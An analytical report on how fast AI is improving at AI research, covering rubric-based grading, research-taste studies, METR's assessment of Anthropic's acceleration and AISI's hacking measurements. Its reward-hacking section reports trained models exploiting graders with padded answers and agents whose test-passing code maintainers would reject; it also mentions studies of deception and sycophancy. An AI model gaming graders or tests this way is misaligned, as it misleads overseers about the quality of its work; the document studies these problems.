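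### Skills that nobody scores

Models acquire many skills without any checker. By learning to predict enormous amounts of text in pretraining, a model picks up some ability at whatever people write about, including rhetoric, negotiation and military strategy. Even R1-Zero depended on pretraining. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could produce plausible answers, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

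Skills that are hard to check still improve, though probably more slowly. Redwood Research thinks that where developers don't use a lot of reinforcement learning, taste and judgement improve mostly through pretraining, and that progress in pretraining is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. The figure is a rough guess. A slower skill could still become superhuman first if pretraining had already brought it close to the best human level.

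Pretraining may be less good at taking a skill past the level of the best human specialists, because it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the automatic checker rewards any answer that works, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

### Written criteria as a substitute for a checker

Developers can also build a grader for work that has no answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions in medicine and science. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, such as facts to include and mistakes to avoid. A smaller model then used the rubric to score 16 attempts at the question, and training continued much as it did for R1-Zero. In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical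 conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on the smaller model's simple ratings out of ten.

This weakens the claim that softer skills must lag. Someone has to supply good reference answers, but only once per question, after which a model can grade any number of attempts. The reference answers seem to matter. In one comparison on HealthBench, models trained with rubrics based on them scored 35.9%, while models trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0% and models trained with simple ratings scored 23.9%.

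Model graders also help with skills that can already be checked automatically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Zhou and colleagues used a model to compare the reasoning in groups of attempts that had all received the same score, from which the model being trained would otherwise have learned nothing. This improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks by 7.6% on average. Better graders will help persuasion and strategy, but they will also help coding, so they won't necessarily close the gap.

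### When the score rises but the work gets worse

A model that trains against a grader for long enough tends to find the grader's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this by training models against a single grader and having three stronger models judge the same answers. Among the criteria that a weak grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend.

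The stronger grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model learned to write longer answers with more claims. On the medical questions, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model 78.4% of the time. The judges could share blind spots, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

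These results also cast some doubt on the 31% gain on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to score answers during training and to grade the final test. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same model as their weak grader. Some of the gain may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini scores higher even though they are no better. The 7% gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but easier to trust.

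Researchers are working on defences. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the rubric keeps changing. For now, exploitation limits how long developers can train against a soft grader. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based scores for 10,400 steps, but when it trained R1, it used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 steps of the final stage, because more steps with those rewards risked reward hacking.

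Code has the same problem in a milder form. METR (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large software projects and found that code which functioned correctly often couldn't be used as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Benchmarks that score only whether the code works would miss this. Agents have become much more capable since that study, which used models from early 2025, but more capable agents are also better at finding gaps in a test. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (Takase, 2026) summarises a June 2026 paper from the Qwen team, which concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding agent improves. Developers therefore have to keep improving their tests along with their models, which is much easier when the task is to write a faster kernel than when it is to judge which experiment to run.

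## Which parts of AI research are hard to check, and how do AI systems do on them?

Automatic checking can make AI systems superhuman at AI research only if the checkable parts make up most of the job, or if skill at those parts transfers to the rest. AI systems are now very good at research tasks that can be scored easily and reliably. There is much less evidence on open-ended research, and most of it is discouraging.

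### Sorting the work

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on easily checked software tasks, found AI systems strongest on work that they can test easily and that needs no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He thinks that not much of today's AI research clearly meets both conditions. The table below covers only checking and mostly uses his examples.

| Work | How to check it | Cheap to check? |
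|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a fully specified model | Compare it with a slow, correct version at small scale, and time both | Yes |
| Building well-specified research tools | Run tests | Yes |
| Improving an agent's prompts | Run a good benchmark | Usually |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Train a large model and see whether quality suffers | No |
| Building tasks for reinforcement learning | Partly by running them, partly by judgement | Unclear |
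| Choosing ideas, designing experiments, interpreting results | Ask experts, or wait to see what works | No |

The goal of a full-scale training run is clear, but testing against it is expensive. For example, engineers can save time by letting machines run out of sync, but this may slightly harm what the model learns, and a small test might not reveal the harm.

Greenblatt's own trials suggest that how much a task depends on good ideas matters as much as how easy it is to check. On two very large software projects, his agents did what he estimated was 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. The task was to improve something that people had already optimised well, and the agents mostly made small changes because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are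 one person's estimates on tasks he doesn't name, but difficulty in checking can't explain the gap, because both kinds of task were easy to check.

### Research with a clear score

Anthropic's training-code task, on which Claude sped up the code about 52-fold on average, is about as easy to check as AI research gets. The NanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison with much more human effort. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified each record by how original its idea was and where the idea came from.

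Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new software library, produced a speedup of about 21 times. Successive speedups multiply, so deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. This is some evidence that a lot of progress requires little research taste. However, the contest undervalues deep ideas that are useful elsewhere. The third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training, which developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. Some of the shallow gains depended on sophisticated work by other people, as when one contributor got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released library.

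Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and none introduced a new idea, although one agent found a bug that people had missed for months. This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. Only about a third of the records since January 2025 introduced new ideas, so four records picked at random from that period would all lack one about 20% of the time (0.67⁴). METR also doesn't know how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used, or how closely people directed them.

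METR later estimated that each 1% speedup had taken people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder. The estimate is very uncertain, but at that average rate a fourfold speedup would take about 2,200 hours. A researcher can get a fourfold speedup on Anthropic's task within a working day, so Anthropic's starting code must leave far more room for easy improvements. Claude's 52-fold speedup therefore doesn't mean it has outdone the speedrun's contributors.

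Agents with large budgets have come closer to doing so. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that spent two weeks in spring 2026 on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and mainly allows changes to the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. In about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time, they got down to 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. In Prime Intellect's later comparison of models, the human record was 2,600 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in 8.7 days, which closed 82% of the gap to that record. If both results come from the same contest, people had moved well ahead again, perhaps with AI help. METR (2026) cautioned in July that successes are overrepresented in published reports of AI contributions to such problems, so typical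 results are probably worse.

In 2025, METR found a gap between code that works and code that people can use, and that gap has persisted. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the bug fixes that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even in coding, AI systems could therefore reach superhuman test scores some time before their work is superhuman.

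### Research without a clear score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the harder part of AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. One of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

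One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data whose right answers aren't yet known. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model time, GPU credits, web access, and AI reviewers for its drafts.

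The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing problems such as four rented machines that kept crashing. People had to patch one fault in the agent software, but otherwise only extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

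The graders scored both papers poorly, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but that the agents handled the next steps badly. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Within 14 hours, the alarm agent had tried six approaches and rejected them all based on small tests. It then wrote a paper claiming that no useful signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work.

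The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders did. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Research taste therefore seems to include several skills that AI systems are acquiring at different rates. These agents could propose plausible ideas, but they couldn't tell when a failed test was too weak to rule an idea out, or design a better test.

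Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to see whether the first setup had caused the failure. The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly cycling through hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It made one real improvement by finding data that had changed naturally rather than artificially but, like the first agent, it failed to make a new contribution.

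Two case studies show that an agent can do all the engineering in a project and still do bad research, but they can't show how often this happens. If we count the repeat as a third independent failure, a system that succeeds 63% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing all three times. Also, nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, and the original authors had taken months. The shortage of time probably mattered little, since the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices and the first two agents left money unspent.

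The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are a good reason to doubt that mid-2026 agents could run research projects alone, but they are a poor basis for predicting what agents will do in 2028.

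OpenAI's internal figures cover many more tasks. OpenAI reports that over six months in 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. That share may understate how much open-ended work depends on people, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. But an intervention could be a brief clarification, and we don't know how many of the agents would have failed without one.

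Agents have made more difference to troubleshooting at OpenAI. Several teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI therefore still has to automate the part of research with the least evidence of success.

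### Giving open problems a score

Researchers can sometimes make an open-ended problem checkable by choosing a measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, and usually measured each with three to five benchmarks. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for training methods to reduce each failure in a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

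For each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so neglecting any benchmark would lower their score sharply. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%.

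The best methods worked for all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents never saw and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, according to Anthropic. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic had reported earlier in 2026 that agents outperformed human researchers on another alignment problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

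Another experiment is more informative about research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. This is evidence that agents don't need people to point them in the right direction, at least when a program can score every attempt and the agents can read the existing literature.

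People still had to choose what to measure before the agents began, and much of the judgement went into that choice. They inspected examples from every benchmark before accepting it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The methods also seem to have a side effect that the measurements missed. The best method for each of the ten failures lowered the small model's score on following instructions. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the check, but noise alone would lower all ten scores only about once in a thousand times. A careful researcher would probably investigate that pattern before recommending the methods.

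### Will research taste remain the limit?

Greenblatt thinks AI systems' taste improves slowly in part because taste in one field doesn't currently carry over well to others. To get more out of expensive experiments than the best human experts, an AI would need taste at least as good as theirs. He thinks AI systems are at least several years from that at the current rate. If he is right, new models will keep improving at research engineering while people continue to choose the questions and judge the results. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed fit this prediction well.

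AI systems might instead learn research taste by running many fast experiments. An agent that ran one 30-minute experiment after another would complete about 17,500 in a year, and a developer could reward it for predicting which ones would succeed. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI that reliably judged research quality could also drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers rejected the bad papers, but had no good papers to review, so we don't know whether they could tell good from bad. If AI systems can learn taste from fast experiments, agents trained on many short projects should make better decisions on long projects in fields they haven't seen.

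The main difficulty is that results from small experiments can be misleading. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. An agent that learned only from experiments on small models might learn to reject those innovations. Developers usually can't afford to train agents on projects as expensive as the real ones, though Greenblatt thinks it might not be hard to transfer skill from smaller projects.

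Cheap experiments could also make taste less important without improving it, because researchers could test more ideas and keep the best. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An agent that tests 1,000 ideas would therefore match a researcher who tests ten but whose ideas are on average 1.7 standard deviations better. Another hundredfold increase, to 100,000 ideas, adds only 1.2 standard deviations.

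This could explain much of the result on alignment failures. The agents' best method was the best of roughly 150, while people had proposed only about four ideas per failure. Even if the agents' ideas were no better on average than people's, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. On this view, research should speed up as experiments become cheaper, even if agents remain bad at open-ended questions.

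Running many tests can make up for poor research taste only when the tests are cheap and reliably identify the best idea. A thousand tests cost $10,000 at $10 each, but $100 million at $100,000 each. Agents also have to run the tests they can afford, and those in the first two open-ended studies stopped before spending their full budgets. Greenblatt has had some success getting his agents to compensate for poor taste by working much more thoroughly, which includes doing a lot of low-value work.

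The dispute therefore depends on how much progress at the leading companies comes from cheap tests. As Greenblatt understands it, a lot of that progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed it up considerably. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If frontier development depends heavily on expensive experiments, poor taste could delay superhuman AI research until well after superhuman coding. That would make hacking more likely to become superhuman before AI research, but it would matter less for the comparison with strategy, which also requires good judgement where tests are slow or impossible.

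## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

If very fast engineers with mediocre taste can speed up AI development, companies that rely heavily on coding agents should already be improving their models faster. Anthropic probably is, and the best outside estimate is that its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. But its staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between these figures.

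### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can't save more time than that part takes. The same is true of research. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time. Coding 12 times as fast makes the project about 1.6 times as fast. Instant coding makes it 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 times as fast, and no coding agent can do better than that. The other 60% of the time still goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean.

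An engineer can therefore be right that AI has made her coding 12 times as fast even if her company is developing models less than twice as fast. A 12-fold speedup would have to apply to about 55% of the work to double the pace of a whole project.

The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code takes less effort to write, researchers build tools and run experiments that they would previously have skipped. Some of these turn out to be useful, so the real gain can be larger than the formula predicts. It can also be smaller, if the extra experiments have to wait for the same chips.

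### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its employees. The data included benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and measures of staff AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

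METR would have found a large acceleration surprising beforehand. Research has diminishing returns, and progress has depended on growth in computing power, so speeding it up that much would probably have required remarkable growth in other inputs.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

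Three of the models behind this estimate were unreleased. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's own published estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure by adding the newer models.

The unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which also makes it less likely that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that explanation. The leap was still large, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts it at more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months.

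The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other companies.

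Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers work that a program or a language model can grade, and leaves out "messy" tasks whose goals are harder to define.

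This limit matters for the research-first order because easily graded tasks include most of coding but little of research taste, so a doubling on them could occur alongside much slower improvement in judgement. METR accepts that the index could overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on such tasks, but adds that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

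METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a big research breakthrough might have started it, but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

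The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI's share is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7. The table below repeats the calculation for some of METR's other estimates and for the case where AI caused only half of the increase.

| Growth since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) | Rate with AI's part alone, if AI caused 50% | If AI caused 80% |
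|---|---|---|
| 1.1: lowest alternative analysis | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4: models from all developers | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9: main estimate | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8: top of the confidence interval | 1.90 | 2.44 |

METR guessed 80% with an acceleration of about twofold in mind, so the share might be quite different if the true acceleration is 1.1-fold or 2.8-fold. The comparison is also with Anthropic's earlier pace, and Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. The effect would probably be larger if the comparison were with a company that used no AI.

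Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much research time AI must eliminate to produce a figure of 1.72. If all progress came from research, AI would have to eliminate about 42%. But some progress comes from using more computing power. Suppose half of progress did before October 2025, and that this half has continued at the same pace. Research would then have to contribute 2.44 times as much as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.44 = 1.72), and AI would have to eliminate about 59% of research time.

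Coding and debugging take up much of a researcher's day, so faster engineering could plausibly account for either figure without any improvement in research taste. This fits METR's interviews, in which Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to an Associated Press story on KSL, METR concluded that AI can't yet make major autonomous contributions to the core steps of training a model. But staff described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

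So a company can roughly double its pace while people still choose the questions and judge the results. That doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in that finding.

### What Anthropic said

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe some of what was missing. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This problem is greatest for the 80% figure, because readers can see the guess but little of the reasoning behind it.

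Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the removed material was commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that he agreed with much of what METR had concluded, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was difficult to pin down by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

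Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded twofold. Anthropic also said in the private version that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private indicators.

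The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Once AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, the company is supposed to have stronger security and monitoring in place. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

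On 2 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon meet the definition, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (2026). An updated filing on 10 November indicated that the company should treat the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

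The updated filing is weaker confirmation of a doubling than it appears, because the policy applies when Anthropic expects such an acceleration as well as when it observes one, and the 2 November filing referred to expectations about future models. With METR's central figures, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling.

### Code counts and the automation index

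Anthropic has also published simpler measures of how much work Claude does, and these have risen much faster than the index. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported this figure itself, without an audit, days after filing to go public.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much time it saves. An engineer who spends an hour describing a program and another hour checking it has still spent two hours, even if Claude wrote every line. Claude may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

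The same objection applies to code output per person. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It cautioned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. If a company's code output rises eightfold while its models improve twice as fast, each line of code is contributing much less progress than before.

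Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, is closer to what we want to know. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. AI does help with the rest, so the index leaves out much of its effect.

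A more serious weakness of the index is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the models tend to give AI too much credit for joint work, the index will be too high. If newer models do this more than older ones, or rate differently in other ways, part of the index's rise could also be spurious. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

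Even an accurate index wouldn't show how important the work was. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects while people lead the ones that determine how good the next model is, which would fit METR's finding about autonomous contributions. This is also a reason to be wary of Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic has presumably handed over the easiest work first, so the last 20% could take much longer to automate than the first 20%.

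### Can people judge their own uplift?

METR's best-known experiment on AI and productivity is a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, so a difference in average time between the two groups of tasks is probably due to AI.

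AI increased the time the developers took by 19%. They had predicted beforehand that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but going by their later estimate, the developers would have thought it took 48.

The slowdown result is out of date because those developers mostly used older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools probably speed developers up. It also found that its method no longer worked well, partly because many developers didn't want to do tasks without AI. If developers don't submit the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the speedup. The earlier finding that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down is still relevant, although nobody has shown that people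 today are wrong by as much.

METR turned to surveys partly because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise very hard to study. In May 2026, METR (2026) described a survey with one question about how much faster AI had made people's work and three about how much more value they produced. Gains in speed and value can differ a lot. Someone who uses AI to finish five extra charts in an afternoon has worked much faster, but has added little value if nobody needed the charts. METR warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions like these accurately.

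Anthropic's internal surveys have had more basic problems. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

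In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

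In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already questioned a smaller claim. It proposed a demanding interpretation of "4x", under which Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one where staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

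A definition like this helps because it makes respondents count the parts of their job that AI doesn't help with. An employee who answers "12" after thinking about a program that took an hour instead of a day and a half is probably reporting the speedup on that one task rather than on their whole job. If the same kinds of people answered the same question both times, the rise from about 6 to 12 within months may still indicate that staff find the newer models considerably more useful, but we can't infer from it how much more useful.

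### Does METR's report answer the sceptics?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam was sceptical that AI is rapidly getting better at AI research. If it were, he argued, its success on real research problems from a leading company should be rising, but he read OpenAI's results on such tasks as flat.

METR's findings are good evidence against the view that AI isn't speeding up model development at all. They cover unreleased models, which sceptics working from public data couldn't have seen in September. But they don't really answer Naam's point about research tasks, because METR studied a different company and its main measure covers tasks that are easy to grade. Models could improve twice as fast on those tasks because people have better coding tools, while the models' own ability to do open-ended research barely changes. The poor papers that agents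 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues suggest this is at least possible.

Another objection is that progress may have sped up because developers changed how they train models. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that three began to rise about two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so Epoch AI couldn't separate the causes.

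The arrival of reasoning models can't easily explain METR's result. The first ones appeared in late 2024, well within METR's baseline period, so they should have raised the earlier rate. A later improvement in training could have had a similar effect, though, and METR itself gives other causes a large role in late 2025. METR claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, which is plausible but depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic removed.

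The result also may not apply to other companies. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone's models, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup with Gemini 4 Argon. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. That forecast may still be about right outside Anthropic. A similar investigation at OpenAI, including its results on open-ended research tasks, would be the most useful way to find out.

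## Which other capabilities come with superhuman coding?

Training models to code could make them superhuman at hacking before they become superhuman at AI research, as Claude Mythos Preview's unplanned hacking skill suggests. Whether it could also make them superhuman at other skills first depends on how coding practice improves those skills.

Superhuman coding could bring other skills with it in three ways. First, some skills use the same knowledge. A programmer who understands a piece of software well enough to rewrite it can often see how it might fail, which should help a lot with hacking but hardly at all with persuasion. Second, some skills need the same working habits. An agent that has learned to pursue a goal for hours, notice its mistakes and change its plan should be better at any long task at a computer. Third, superhuman coding could come from a general ability that improves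 performance at almost everything, which should help with persuasion and strategy too.

### Hacking

Hacking should benefit in all three ways. Anthropic explains in *Claude Project Glasswing* that a model which can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its security flaws. An exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw, is also easy to check because it either works or doesn't.

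The best independent measurements of AI hacking ability come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives models self-contained security problems and estimates how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. AISI calculates an equivalent doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, so models have been improving at hacking and software engineering at similar rates.

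Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't tell how much better, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what the models can do. But the results may also overstate the models' ability, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. AISI doesn't know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at security tasks than Mythos Preview, which suggests that part of the jump was a one-off.

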